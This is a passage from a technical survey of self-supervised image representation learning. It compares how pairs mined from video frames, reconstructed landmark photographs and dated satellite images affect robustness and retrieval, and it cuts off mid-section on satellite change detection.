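Wong and Kolter's lighting pairs exist only because someone photographed each scene several times. Video supplies pairs without that effort. A person who films a dog crossing a room records hundreds of pictures of the dog from slightly different angles and in different postures, and any two of them form a pair. Objects rarely vanish or turn into something else within a second or two, so frames close together in time probably show the same dog, even though nobody has labelled them. This assumption fails when the video cuts to another scene, the camera pans away or the dog walks out of the picture.

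Contrastive learning can use these pairs directly, in place of the two edited crops of one photograph that SimCLR and similar methods use.

### What cropping teaches and what video adds

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured which changes such methods teach a network to ignore. They used sets of pictures that show an object under one kind of change, including 1,000 objects that had been filmed on a turntable. For each unit of the network's representation, they set a threshold so that the unit "fires" on a fixed share of all images, equal to the share that belongs to one class. The unit's invariance for class y is then

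I_y(i) = L_y(i) / G(i)

where G(i) is the share of all images on which unit i fires, and L_y(i) is the average share of the altered pictures of class y on which it fires. Because G(i) is fixed, a unit scores well only if it keeps firing on an object as the object turns and stays quiet for most other things. The final score averages the best units for each class and expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum.

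After training on ImageNet photographs without their labels, the contrastive method MoCo v2 scored 84.2 for occlusion, compared with 80.9 for a network trained with the labels. It scored lower than that network on viewpoint (85.2 against 89.5) and lighting direction (90.3 against 94.6). Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to cropping, which hides part of an object, as an obstacle would, but never turns the object around.

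Crops can also mislead a model, because two crops of a living room may show a couch and a refrigerator, and the loss then trains the model to represent them similarly. In a test of this effect, MoCo v2 was trained either on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset or on the same number of single objects cut out of COCO. On test pictures that showed one object each, mean average precision was 71.9 after training on scenes and 75.3 after training on single objects.

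They then used 118,000 pairs of video frames, with the frames in each pair at least 40 frames apart. One version paired whole frames. Another also tracked regions through the video, matching each region to the most similar one in later frames.

| Training pairs | Occlusion | Viewpoint | Direction of light | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one frame | 81.7 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 30.3% |
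| Two frames | 79.9 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 29.3% |
| Two frames and tracked regions | 83.3 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 36.5% |

Pairing whole frames improved the scores for viewpoint and light by about 2 points each, but slightly lowered the occlusion score and ImageNet accuracy. Tracking regions reversed both losses. It also cropped the training pictures so that each came closer to showing a single object, which the COCO experiment suggests would help even without video. Purushwalkam and Gupta did not train on regions from a single frame, so it is unclear how much of the last row's gain comes from changes between frames.

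*Watching the World Go By* (Gordon, Ehsani and colleagues, 2020) had already tried frame pairs on a larger pool. The team searched YouTube for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, removed videos in which too few pixels changed (mostly music uploads with a still picture), and saved four frames from each remaining video, five seconds apart. This produced 960,000 frames from 240,000 videos in under a day on one machine. The team then discarded the search terms and did not check whether the videos showed the objects named, though many did not.

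VINCE trains a network to recognise which frames come from the same video. With a small ResNet-18, pairing two crops of one frame gave 35.8% accuracy on ImageNet, pairing different frames of the same video gave 38.1%, and comparing several frames per video at once gave 40.0%. With a ResNet-50, the total gain shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 (53.6% to 54.4%). The larger network was also trained with stronger blurring and recolouring, so either its size or these edits could explain the smaller gain.

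Neither study ran a standard robustness test, but Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) did in *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*. Their method, VIVI, used 3.7 million videos from the YouTube-8M collection with almost no filtering. A program split each video into shots wherever the colours changed abruptly. The researchers trained a network to give frames from the same shot similar representations and to predict the representation of one shot from others in the same video. They then adapted the network to 19 varied image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Average accuracy was 59.4% when they trained on single frames, 61.3% when they paired frames within shots and 62.5% when they added shot prediction.

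To test robustness, Tschannen and colleagues trained a version of VIVI on the videos and all of labelled ImageNet together. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it scored 62.2% on single frames (pm-0) and 46.3% when it also had to classify every neighbouring frame correctly (pm-10). An ordinary ImageNet network scored 68.0% and 49.9%. VIVI's drop was smaller, 15.9 points against 18.1, but they note that this difference is within the error bars. Its lower accuracy on single frames is better established, since the two confidence intervals do not overlap. In 2019, then, there was little sign that training on video made a classifier more robust, even to the changes that occur in video.

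### Collecting VideoNet

In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) suspected that the choice of videos was part of the problem. Existing collections were either limited to human actions or badly unbalanced, so the team built a new one, VideoNet, to resemble ImageNet.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they retrieved 5,000 video clips whose titles contained the category's name or a synonym. They then used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to classify the first 100 frames of each clip. They discarded clips shorter than ten seconds and clips where the network's top prediction didn't match the search category in any of those frames. Of the 5 million clips, 1.18 million remained, or about 24%.

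ImageNet-A was built with the opposite filter, which kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. VideoNet's filter needs just one frame that the classifier recognises, so the rest of the video can show the object in positions that the classifier would miss. This makes it less strict than a filter that checks each image separately, but it still removes videos that start with the object at an unusual angle and keep it there. It also can't guarantee a good pair, because the object may have left the view by the time the training frames occur.

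Parthasarathy and colleagues describe their training as self-supervised. They did not label the videos themselves, and the loss does not use labels, but the pool of videos depends heavily on labels. People chose the 1,000 category names, uploaders wrote the titles, and the classifier that checked the videos had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. The researchers also trained a final layer on labelled ImageNet before the classification tests.

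### How VITO trains on a clip

The learning method, VITO, draws frames uniformly at random from 2.56 seconds of video. Two frames drawn this way are on average 0.85 seconds apart, much closer than VINCE's five-second steps. VITO then crops, flips, blurs and recolours each frame, so its pairs combine natural and synthetic variation.

Standard crops can be as small as 8% of the picture. That works for ImageNet, where one object usually fills the photograph, but two small crops of a video frame may show different things. Parthasarathy and colleagues raised the minimum to 40%. This improved the segmentation score on the PASCAL dataset by 1.7 points of mIoU, a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones.

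A ResNet-50 turns each view into a grid of feature vectors h[i, j], one for each part of the picture. Most methods simply average them. VITO takes a weighted average instead:

ĥ = Σᵢⱼ m[i, j] · h[i, j], with m = softmax(a(h))

Here a is a small network that gives each position a score, and softmax converts the scores to positive weights that add up to 1. Because the network has to set the weights from one frame without seeing the other, it learns which kinds of content tend to persist and also distinguish one video from the rest. In one example, a bird and the background were equally stable, but the weights fell mostly on the bird, presumably because many other videos have similar backgrounds. VITO does this at two levels of detail, joins the results and passes them through another small network to get the final representation z.

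The loss is a version of the contrastive loss from the first section. For views i and j of one clip it is

L(i, j) = −log [ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ) / ( exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ) + Σₙ exp(zᵢ · z′ₙ) ) ]

where n runs over frames from other videos in the same batch. The network in training produces z, and a slowly updated copy of it, whose weights are a running average, produces z′. The total adds up L(i, j) for all pairs of different views.

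Suppose three frames come from other videos, each with a product of 0. If the two views of the clip have a product of 2, the loss is −log(7.39/10.39), or 0.34. If their product is also 0, the loss rises to 1.39. The network can lower the loss by representing what the two frames share and other videos lack, such as the kind of animal, and ignoring what differs between them, such as the animal's posture.

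### Robustness results

Parthasarathy and colleagues froze each network, trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels and tested the resulting classifier. The MoCLR and DINO models in the table learned from edited versions of ImageNet photographs, without labels or video. The VIVI model in the table is the version trained on video alone.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-0 | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-10 | ImageNet-A |
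|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 76.1% | 67.7% | 52.4% | 2.2% |
| MoCLR, ImageNet | 71.4% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 3.7% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 75.3% | 65.2% | 52.0% | 5.0% |
| VIVI, YouTube-8M | 62.6% | 57.9% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| VITO, VideoNet | 66.2% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 5.4% |

VITO had the highest scores on both robustness tests, despite being 10 points less accurate than the supervised network on ImageNet itself. It also beat two networks trained specifically for robustness. The one trained on images with altered textures scored 51.7% on pm-10, and the one trained on worst-case pixel edits scored 51.6%.

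Tschannen and colleagues reported confidence intervals of about 3 points either way for the same video test. VITO's 2.9-point lead over supervised training on single frames could therefore be due to chance, but its 4.8-point lead on pm-10 is more convincing.

It is less clear that VITO is steadier from one frame to the next. Its accuracy fell by 13.4 points between pm-0 and pm-10, compared with 15.3 for the supervised network but 13.2 for DINO, which was not trained on video. VITO already had nearly all of its advantage over DINO on single frames. One explanation is that training on video made VITO better at handling video's motion blur and compression.

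For the same reason, VITO's effective robustness is hard to estimate. A line fitted to ImageNet-trained models would make VITO look extremely robust, but VITO was trained on different data, which is the problem that Shi and colleagues identified. Parthasarathy and colleagues do not report effective robustness.

Both 5.4% and 2.2% are very low scores on ImageNet-A. The supervised ResNet-50 was at a particular disadvantage because the test consists of photographs that two such networks misclassified. DINO reached 5.0% without video, so most of the improvement over supervised training doesn't require it.

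The third test, ImageNet-3DCC, applies synthetic corruptions that account for the depth of a scene, such as fog, a shift in focus, motion blur and camera jitter. Parthasarathy and colleagues plotted how far each model's accuracy fell below its accuracy on clean images. VITO lost the least at every severity, and at the highest it lost about 10 points less than the supervised network. VITO's accuracy on clean images was also about 10 points lower, so the two must have been roughly equally accurate at the highest severity. At milder severities, where the gap in losses was smaller, the supervised network was probably still more accurate.

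Another experiment used pictures that people can recognise only by their overall shape, including edge drawings, blurred images and objects with the wrong texture. VITO's accuracy differed from that of humans by 15.7 points on average, compared with 21.5 for the supervised network. This is some evidence that training on videos of objects moving and deforming makes a network rely more on shape.

An ablation that changes one ingredient at a time separates the effect of the pool from that of the learning method, but only for segmentation and object detection.

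| Method | Training data | PASCAL segmentation (mIoU) | COCO detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCLR | VideoNet, single frames | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| VITO | YouTube-8M | 71.8 | 42.7 |
| VITO | AudioSet | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VITO | VideoNet | 75.5 | 43.6 |

When the training data was VideoNet, switching from MoCLR to VITO added 2.7 points on PASCAL. When the method was VITO, training on VideoNet added 1.9 points over AudioSet and 3.7 over YouTube-8M, so the choice of method and the choice of dataset had effects of similar size. Switching to VITO brings in larger crops and weighted pooling as well as pairs of frames, so if those other changes also help, the pairs alone must add less than 2.7 points.

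No such comparison exists for the robustness tests. A MoCLR network trained on single VideoNet frames and tested on ImageNet-Vid-Robust would have shown whether VITO gains from seeing objects change over time or only from seeing video frames. VIVI's low scores do show that training on video isn't enough by itself.

### What such pairs can teach in theory

Nothing in the loss refers to viewpoint or shape. What the network learns to ignore depends on what happens to change within a pair. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this into a theorem. They suppose that a smooth, invertible function f produces every image from hidden variables, which divide into content c and style s. The two images of a pair are

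x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

The first assumption is that content is exactly the same in both images. The second is that a random subset of the style variables changes each time, so a pair may differ in posture but not in position. Content and style do not have to be independent. For instance, a dog's breed can affect how it usually stands.

Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they proved that an encoder g recovers the content if it minimises

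E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term pulls the two representations of a pair together. The second is the entropy H, which is large when representations are spread out. This term prevents the encoder from giving the same output for every image, which would make the first term zero. The contrastive loss approximates this objective when it compares each pair with many other examples.

Here, "recovers" means that the content, but not the style, can be worked out from the representation. Individual numbers in the representation need not correspond to individual properties, such as breed.

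For video, "content" means whatever stays constant in a clip, whether or not it is useful. When Gordon and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of a frame from a news programme, VINCE returned frames from other videos by the same news source, apparently because of the logo, which counts as content under this definition. They also recoloured and cropped their frames, partly to stop the network from identifying a video by its average colour. In the theorem's terms, such edits move colour from content to style.

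Some changes that matter for robustness rarely occur within a clip. A 2.56-second clip is too short to show day turning into night, so the theorem gives no reason to expect VITO to learn to ignore the difference between them. The opposite problem arises when a clip includes a change that alters the label, such as a traffic light turning red, because VITO may then learn to ignore a difference that matters.

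The assumption that f is invertible is also doubtful for real video. It requires an image to determine all its hidden variables, but we often can't work out an object's hidden side from the picture.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, examined how things actually change between frames. They used more than 300,000 transitions of objects that annotators had outlined in YouTube videos and in recordings from a car, and measured changes in each object's position and size. Most changes were tiny and a few were very large. The data fit a distribution of the form

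p(change) ∝ exp(−λ·|change|^α)

with α close to 0.5. A normal distribution has α = 2, and lower values mean more tiny changes and more big jumps.

Klindt and colleagues proved that one can recover more from this pattern than von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem guarantees. If the hidden factors are independent, their changes follow such a distribution with α below 2, and a model reproduces the distribution of frame pairs exactly, then the model's factors match the true ones except possibly in order and sign. This works because two factors seldom change a lot at once when big changes are rare. For example, an object usually moves mainly sideways or mainly up and down, whereas a model that mixed the two directions would predict mostly diagonal movement.

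Several of the assumptions fail in practice, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Factors are not independent in their own data, since an object that approaches the camera changes both position and apparent size. Their practical method also used α = 1 because the mathematics is simpler, and no model trained on finite data matches the distribution exactly. The measurements are useful even without the theorem, because if most neighbouring frames are nearly identical, a contrastive method learns little from most pairs, and a longer gap between frames makes a substantial change more likely.

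The two theorems also serve different aims. Klindt and colleagues want a representation from which position and size can still be read. Contrastive training on frame pairs is meant to discard them. Discarding them helps a classifier but should hurt any task that depends on where the camera was.

### Image and video objectives with the same data

*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) is the most careful test of whether video makes better image representations. Most earlier comparisons changed the data, network and length of training along with the objective. Englert and Dubbelman used the same videos, image network and number of training updates (80,000) for every objective. They trained with image objectives on single frames and with video objectives on clips of eight frames.

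Three objectives had both an image and a video version. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides parts of the input and reconstructs their pixels. JEPA predicts features of the hidden parts instead of pixels. Diffusion removes noise added to the input. The researchers then froze the networks and trained small additional layers for each task.

| Objective | ImageNet, image version | ImageNet, video version | Camera rotation, image version | Camera rotation, video version |
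|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 42.7% | 23.6% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| JEPA | 48.3% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 83.8% |
| Diffusion | 25.0% | 17.4% | 84.7% | 88.6% |

Across six tests of classification, segmentation and depth estimation, the image versions did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The other two were a tie and a negligible lead for video, both in depth estimation with diffusion. The video versions did better in all six comparisons on camera pose, which requires working out how the camera turned and moved between frames.

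Even the pose result is weaker evidence about the image network than it seems. The video models had an extra module, trained along with them, that connects the frames. When Englert and Dubbelman removed it from the video MAE, rotation accuracy fell from 90.7% to 84.4%, slightly below the image version. At least for MAE, then, the advantage came from the module and not from a better representation of each frame.

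These results count against the view that training on video works better than training on still images. They are weaker evidence against VITO, because it pulls the representations of two frames together and none of the three video objectives does. The closest method in the study was DINOv2, which trains a model to give matching representations to differently edited views of one image (the study used only its training method, not its curated images). DINOv2 had the best ImageNet accuracy, 62.2%, but only 45.2% on camera rotation. One would expect this of a method that discards viewpoint, although the image version of JEPA did even worse on rotation without matching edited views.

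The study also did not use any standard robustness test, such as ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-3DCC. VITO was less accurate than MoCLR on ImageNet but more accurate on the shifted tests, so a method that is less accurate on ordinary images may still be more robust. The training was also short, and training with the same number of updates does not mean using the same amount of computation, because the objectives process different numbers of frames and views.

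Combining the two kinds of training worked better than using either alone. DINOv2 together with the video MAE scored 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.6% on camera rotation, and beat DINOv2 alone on eight of nine tests. The ImageNet gain was only half a point, but the network learned much more about camera movement without losing accuracy on still images.

### How different the two views should be

Nearly identical frames contain little natural variation, while frames from far apart may have nothing in common. Gordon and colleagues settled on a five-second gap after finding that shorter gaps gave less distinct images and that much longer ones risked large, unpredictable changes. Parthasarathy and colleagues varied the length of the clip they drew frames from. Using 2.56-second clips gave a PASCAL segmentation score 1.0 point higher than using 1.28-second clips, and 3.2-second clips did about as well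 as 2.56-second ones.

In *Beyond Instance Consistency*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the question using crops of photographs instead of video frames. They trained MoCo v2 on COCO scenes with different rules for choosing the two crops, then tested how well it recognised cat and dog breeds. Ordinary random crops gave 38.4% accuracy. Larger crops, which overlap more, reduced this to 29.1%, and smaller crops raised it to 39.8%. Small crops that were not allowed to overlap gave 36.4%, so too much difference also lowered accuracy. When the two crops came from different photographs, accuracy fell to 7.3%.

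More surprisingly, the crops did not have to show the same object. Pairs taken only from the background gave slightly better object detection than ordinary crops (74.7 against 73.3 on the VOC benchmark). Qin and colleagues conclude that two views of a scene share enough in their surroundings, camera angle and colours to be useful. This seems to conflict with Purushwalkam and Gupta's finding that cluttered scenes make poor training pairs, but the two studies used different tests. Purushwalkam and Gupta cropped their test images to one object to see whether a model could tell apart things that usually occur together, and a representation based on surroundings would do badly at that.

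To predict which pairs of views will work, Qin and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to rearrange one set of features to match another. They computed a similarity score from this distance, using patches of the two views and a pretrained network. Accuracy was highest at intermediate scores. Someone mining video could score pairs of frames the same way before training, but the best range may be different because frames differ in pose and movement as well as in framing.

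The non-matching examples also need variety. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) trained networks on up to 95 hours of city walking tours, with the frames in their original order. A contrastive method and DINO both did worse than an MAE. In a contrastive batch of consecutive frames, the non-matching examples show the same street, and the loss pushes them apart even though they should be similar. VITO avoids this by taking its non-matching examples from other videos, so it needs many different videos and not just many hours of footage.

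To find out what was limiting the MAE, Martinović and colleagues shuffled ImageNet once and fed it in as a fixed stream with heavily overlapping batches. The network reached 77.4% accuracy, matching ordinary training. The problem was therefore the near-duplicates within each batch, not the order of the data or the overlap between batches. Their remedy includes skipping 75% of the frames in each batch and favouring crops where something has moved.

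Even well-chosen frames cover a limited range of views, since a camera seldom travels all the way around an object in a few seconds. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, used rendered rooms to test the value of a wider range. They kept the number of training images fixed and drew them from one, two, three or four separate sets of viewpoints. Accuracy on viewpoints the network had never seen rose from 63% with one set to 73% with four. In the same experiment with surface materials, accuracy rose from 64% to 89%, so unfamiliar viewpoints remained much harder for the network than unfamiliar materials.

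## Matching photographs of the same place across viewpoint, time of day and season

Photographs of famous places show changes that a few seconds of video cannot. Over the years, thousands of visitors have photographed the same cathedral from opposite ends of the square, at noon and at midnight. The photographs are in no useful order, so a mining method has to work out which ones belong together. This is hard because two views of the same place may look almost nothing alike. If many details in two pictures fit one rigid 3D shape, the pictures almost certainly show the same building. Satellite images come with map coordinates, so they do not need this geometric matching.

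Most work on photographs concerns retrieval. A system receives a query photograph and ranks a collection so that other pictures of the same place come first. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), reaches 100 when every correct picture ranks above every wrong one. The retrieval scores below cannot be compared with classification accuracy on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

### From tourist photographs to 3D models

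*Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation* (Radenović, Tolias and Chum, 2017) used 7.4 million Flickr photographs, which an earlier project had collected by searching for popular landmarks, cities and countries. Software then grouped the photographs and reconstructed the places in 3D.

The software first finds distinctive spots in each photograph, such as the corner of a window. It describes the patch around each spot with a SIFT descriptor, a list of numbers designed to stay similar under rotation, changes of scale and moderate changes of brightness. It then assigns each list to one of 16 million "visual words" and looks for photographs that share many words, as a search engine does with documents. Unrelated buildings can have similar windows, so the software also checks that the matched spots have a consistent arrangement in both photographs.

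The last stage, structure from motion, calculates where each camera stood and where each matched spot lies in space. These positions must agree with what every camera recorded, so this stage discards photographs that do not fit. Radenović and colleagues report that this removes virtually all mismatches.

An earlier version of the paper, *CNN Image Retrieval Learns from BoW* (2016), gives the exact counts. The software started from 19,546 seed photographs and built 1,474 models. The researchers removed overlapping models, leaving 713 that contained 163,671 photographs, about 2% of the pool. They used 551 models (133,659 photographs) for training and the rest for validation. They also excluded 98 models that contained any picture from two of their test sets.

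Nobody labelled a pair, though people had chosen the search terms and labelled the ImageNet photographs on which the networks first trained.

### Choosing pairs that are hard enough

Two photographs in the same 3D model may show opposite sides of a building, so being in the same model does not make them a match. For each query photograph, Radenović and colleagues took the 100 photographs with the nearest camera positions and compared three ways of choosing a match from them.

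The simplest is to pick the candidate that the network already finds most similar. NetVLAD, an earlier method, did nearly this with geotagged street images, because a GPS position does not reveal which way the camera was pointing. Such pairs teach the network little, since it already represents them similarly. Picking the candidate that shares the most 3D points with the query avoids this circularity, but tends to select almost the same view. The rule that worked best picks at random among candidates that satisfy

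|P(i) ∩ P(q)| / |P(q)| ≥ 0.2 and scale change ≤ 1.5

where P(i) is the set of 3D points visible in photograph i. If the query shows 500 points, a candidate qualifies by showing at least 100 of them at a similar size. For 86.5% of queries, this rule chose a different photograph from the one the network found most similar. The limits keep out pairs with hardly any overlap, which Radenović and colleagues say lead to overfitting.

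Non-matching examples come from other 3D models. For each query, the researchers chose the five photographs most similar to it according to the network, with at most one from any model, and repeated the search three times per pass through the training data. Without this limit, all five would often show the same building. Two models can still cover different sides of the same landmark, so the training may teach the network to treat photographs of its front and back as dissimilar. This is harmless for finding overlapping views but wrong for a classifier that should name the landmark.

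Each pass used about 6,000 queries and 22,000 photographs. The contrastive loss ignored non-matching pairs once they were far enough apart. Retrieval improved consistently when the matching pairs had more varied viewpoints and when the non-matches showed more varied buildings. With the number of queries fixed, training on even 10 models improved retrieval significantly, but the network could overfit to so few places, and using all 551 worked best.

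### Retrieval before and after

Radenović and colleagues tested the networks on Oxford5k and Paris6k, which contain photographs of buildings in the two cities, and on Holidays, which has more varied scenes. The table shows mAP for VGG, an older image network, as they added each part of the method.

| Version of VGG | Oxford5k | Paris6k | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 56.4 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
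| Then trained on mined pairs | 78.4 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| With whitening learned from the pairs | 82.3 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| With generalized-mean pooling | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| With several image sizes combined | 87.9 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

Training on the mined pairs accounts for 22 of the 31.5 points gained on Oxford5k. Whitening rescales the finished representation, and learning it from the same pairs gives less weight to directions in which matching photographs differ. The last two rows come from better processing, not from the mined data. Generalized-mean pooling combines a feature's n values across the image as

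f = ( (1/n) Σ xᵖ )^(1/p)

which is the average when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. VGG learned a p of 2.92, so strong responses count for more than they would in an average, but weaker ones still contribute.

The mined pairs helped much less on Holidays, where they raised the score by 3.2 points. The network started from a higher score there, and landmark training images are less relevant to other scenes. Putting the excluded landmarks back into the training set raised scores by only 0.3 points on average, so leakage of test buildings into training does not explain the gains on Oxford and Paris.

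Training on mined data also gave results comparable to training on human labels. With the larger ResNet-101 network, a rival method trained on a manually cleaned landmark collection scored 86.1 on Oxford5k and 94.5 on Paris6k, while Radenović and colleagues scored 87.8 and 92.7. The two systems differ in design as well as data, so this is only a rough comparison.

Researchers still use the collection, now called SfM-120k. *One Affinity, Two Axes* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning and whitening, and tests on revised versions of the Oxford and Paris sets. *SupScene* (2026) applies the same idea to a different set of 110,000 training images from 503 reconstructed scenes. It counts two images as a match if they overlap by more than 25%, and trains on connected groups of 256 images instead of separate pairs. Both evaluations measure retrieval, so they do not show whether the mined pairs would make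 a classifier more robust.

### Finding the same building at night

Most matching pairs in the original training set show two daylight views. Jenicek and Chum (2019), in *No Fear of the Dark*, explain that even geometrically similar photographs may share few SIFT matches if the lighting differs greatly. The 3D models still contain night photographs, because a picture taken at midnight may match one taken at dusk, which matches one taken in the afternoon, and these links can bring all three into the same model. But the rule requiring shared points then rejects the midnight and afternoon pictures as a pair.

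Jenicek and Chum therefore replaced shared points with a rougher test of position. They represented the part of the building visible in each photograph by a ball, centred on the mean of its 3D points, with their standard deviation as its radius. Two photographs qualified if

volume(Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ) / volume(Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ) > 0.55

and their cameras pointed within 45 degrees of each other. For balls of equal size, the centres must be within about 0.4 of a radius, so the test is strict about position even though it ignores appearance.

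Among the qualifying pairs, they kept the 20,000 with the largest difference in lightness. They measured each photograph's lightness by dropping its lightest 40% and darkest 40% of pixels and averaging the rest, so that picture frames or large obstacles would not distort the result. They report no obvious false matches. But because this measures only brightness, some pairs may contrast a badly exposed daytime picture with a well-exposed one.

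The test used Tokyo 24/7, a set of 1,125 phone photographs from 125 locations, taken in three directions by day, at sunset and at night. Given one photograph, the system had to find the other two of the same view. When networks were trained with the new pairs, the training data included one new pair for every three original pairs. CLAHE, an existing image-processing method, evens out contrast separately in each part of a picture.

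| Training pairs and preprocessing | Tokyo 24/7, all | Day query, night image | Night query, day image | Revised Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.4 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 60.9 |
| With day-night pairs | 83.5 | 67.6 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| Original pairs, CLAHE | 84.1 | not reported | not reported | 60.8 |
| With day-night pairs, CLAHE | 87.0 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 60.2 |

The day-night pairs added 4.1 points overall and 7.5 when the query was a night photograph. CLAHE, a simple contrast correction, added 4.7 points without any new data, so it was at least as useful here as 20,000 mined pairs. Robey and colleagues' experiments on house numbers and traffic signs lacked a baseline of this kind. Using both the pairs and CLAHE worked better than using either alone, so the network learned something from the pairs that contrast correction did not supply. The score on the revised Oxford set dropped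 by less than one point.

Jenicek and Chum also trained a network to correct the lighting, first on 827 pairs of short and long exposures of the same scenes. After further training on the original pairs, it scored 79.8 on Tokyo 24/7, almost the same as with no correction. Adding the day-night pairs raised the score to 86.5. The network was no better than CLAHE and much slower. These tests measure robustness to a real change of lighting, but only for retrieval.

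### Pairs that matching never finds

Mining by reconstruction has a selection bias, because the software can only supply pairs that it managed to connect, and the most useful training pairs are those that existing methods cannot match. The ball test reduces this bias by accepting two photographs that do not match each other directly. Each photograph must still match something in the model, however, so a blurred night picture that matches nothing is never a candidate. The bias is hard to measure because many of the 98% of photographs left out of the models probably show people, meals or places that few others photographed.

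A network can still learn to outperform the matching system that chose its training pairs. A system based on the same 16 million visual words, with two extra stages to refine its rankings, scored 84.9 on Oxford5k and 82.4 on Paris6k. The finished VGG network scored 87.9 and 87.7 without those stages. A network can therefore generalize from moderately hard pairs to harder ones, at least for landmarks in daylight.

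Test data can have the same bias. *Learning Global Camera Poses from Noisy View-Graphs for Structure from Motion* (2026) trains and tests on MegaDepth, a collection of internet photographs of 196 landmarks. No one measured where the cameras stood, so the paper follows common practice and uses positions calculated by COLMAP, a standard reconstruction program, as the correct answers. Photographs that COLMAP cannot place therefore have no correct answer to test against, and any errors in its calculated positions are treated as correct.

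Darkness can make those calculations unreliable. *Dark3R* (2026) compares reconstruction methods on scenes photographed in very low light. On a chapel scene, COLMAP's error in camera position was 0.187, compared with 0.038 for Dark3R, which is designed for low light. On a statue scene, the errors were 0.377 and 0.054. An unknown part of the difference comes from the input, because COLMAP used ordinary processed images and Dark3R used raw sensor data. COLMAP can still work well in low light, and its error on another scene was 0.043.

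One way to avoid the bias is to collect pairs whose location is already known. For Tokyo 24/7, photographers returned to the same places at different times, so no matching software had to recognise the pairs first. *RIPE* (2025) trains a network to find spots that can be matched between photographs. Replacing 20% of its training samples with Tokyo 24/7 pictures substantially improved its ability to locate night photographs in Aachen, Germany. However, collecting such pairs requires fieldwork, and Tokyo 24/7 is tiny compared with the Flickr pool.

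### Satellite images, where coordinates replace matching

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and images of the same place can be matched by their coordinates even if snow has covered every visible feature. *Seasonal Contrast* (Mañas, Lacoste and colleagues, 2021) collected about a million of these images from 200,000 locations, with five dates per location roughly three months apart. Each image covers about 2.65 by 2.65 kilometres.

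To avoid filling the collection with ocean, forest and desert, the program picked one of the 10,000 most populous cities at random, then sampled a point around it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 km. It kept a location only if an image with less than 10% cloud was available near each of the five dates. With 100,000 images, sampling around cities gave 75.5 mAP on BigEarthNet, a land-cover classification test, compared with 72.6 for sampling land uniformly. Matching no longer limits which places can be included, but the cloud rule does, and it probably excludes many places with long rainy seasons.

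A change of season usually preserves the label if the task is to recognise farmland, but not if the task is to detect what changed. Mañas and colleagues wanted one representation for both. From each location they took a reference image, two images from other dates and edited copies made by cropping and recolouring. A shared network processed them all, and three small additional networks mapped its output into separate spaces:

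- one where images of the location stay together despite changes of season and edits
- one where they stay together across seasons but edited copies move apart
- one where edited copies stay together but different seasons move apart

The shared network must therefore retain information about the season, which a later classifier can use or ignore. The table compares this method with MoCo v2 trained on the same million images. All results use a ResNet-18, which the researchers froze before training the layers for each task. BigEarthNet scores are mAP for assigning several land-cover types to an image. OSCD tests urban change detection, and its F1 score combines the share of changes found with the share of detections that are correct.

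| Pre-training | BigEarthNet | EuroSAT land cover | OSCD change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 66.4 | 86.4% | 36.2 |
| MoCo v2, edited copies only | 70.8 | 83.7% | 40.7 |
| MoCo v2, seasonal pairs | 73.6 | 89.5% | 40.1 |
| Seasonal Contrast | 77.0 | 93.1% | 46.9 |

Adding seasonal pairs to MoCo v2 improved both land-cover scores but slightly lowered the change detection score, as expected if the network learned to ignore differences between dates. Using separate spaces improved all three scores. When the researchers trained the whole network on BigEarthNet's labels instead of freezing it, the lead over ImageNet shrank from 10.6 points to 1.4.

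These tests measure transfer, meaning how useful the representation is for a new task. The results are consistent with better classification under seasonal shift, but no experiment tested this by training a classifier on summer images and testing it on winter ones. The researchers even removed the BigEarthNet images that were completely covered by seasonal snow, clouds or cloud shadows.

### Separating the seasons from lasting change

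Two images of a field taken years apart may differ because the crop is ripe in one of them or because someone has built a warehouse there, and only the ripe crop is a harmless variation. *Change-Aware Sampling and Contrastive Learning for Satellite Images* (Mall, Hariharan and Bala, 2023) therefore always treats images of the same place taken a few months apart as matching. It treats images taken several years apart as matching only if the method detects no lasting change, and as non-matching otherwise.

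The network's own representation supplies the estimate of change. Fields vary more over a year than deserts do, so a fixed threshold on distance would mistake many harvests for construction. The method therefore compares long-term and seasonal distances at each location:

change ratio = distance between images years apart / distance between images months apart

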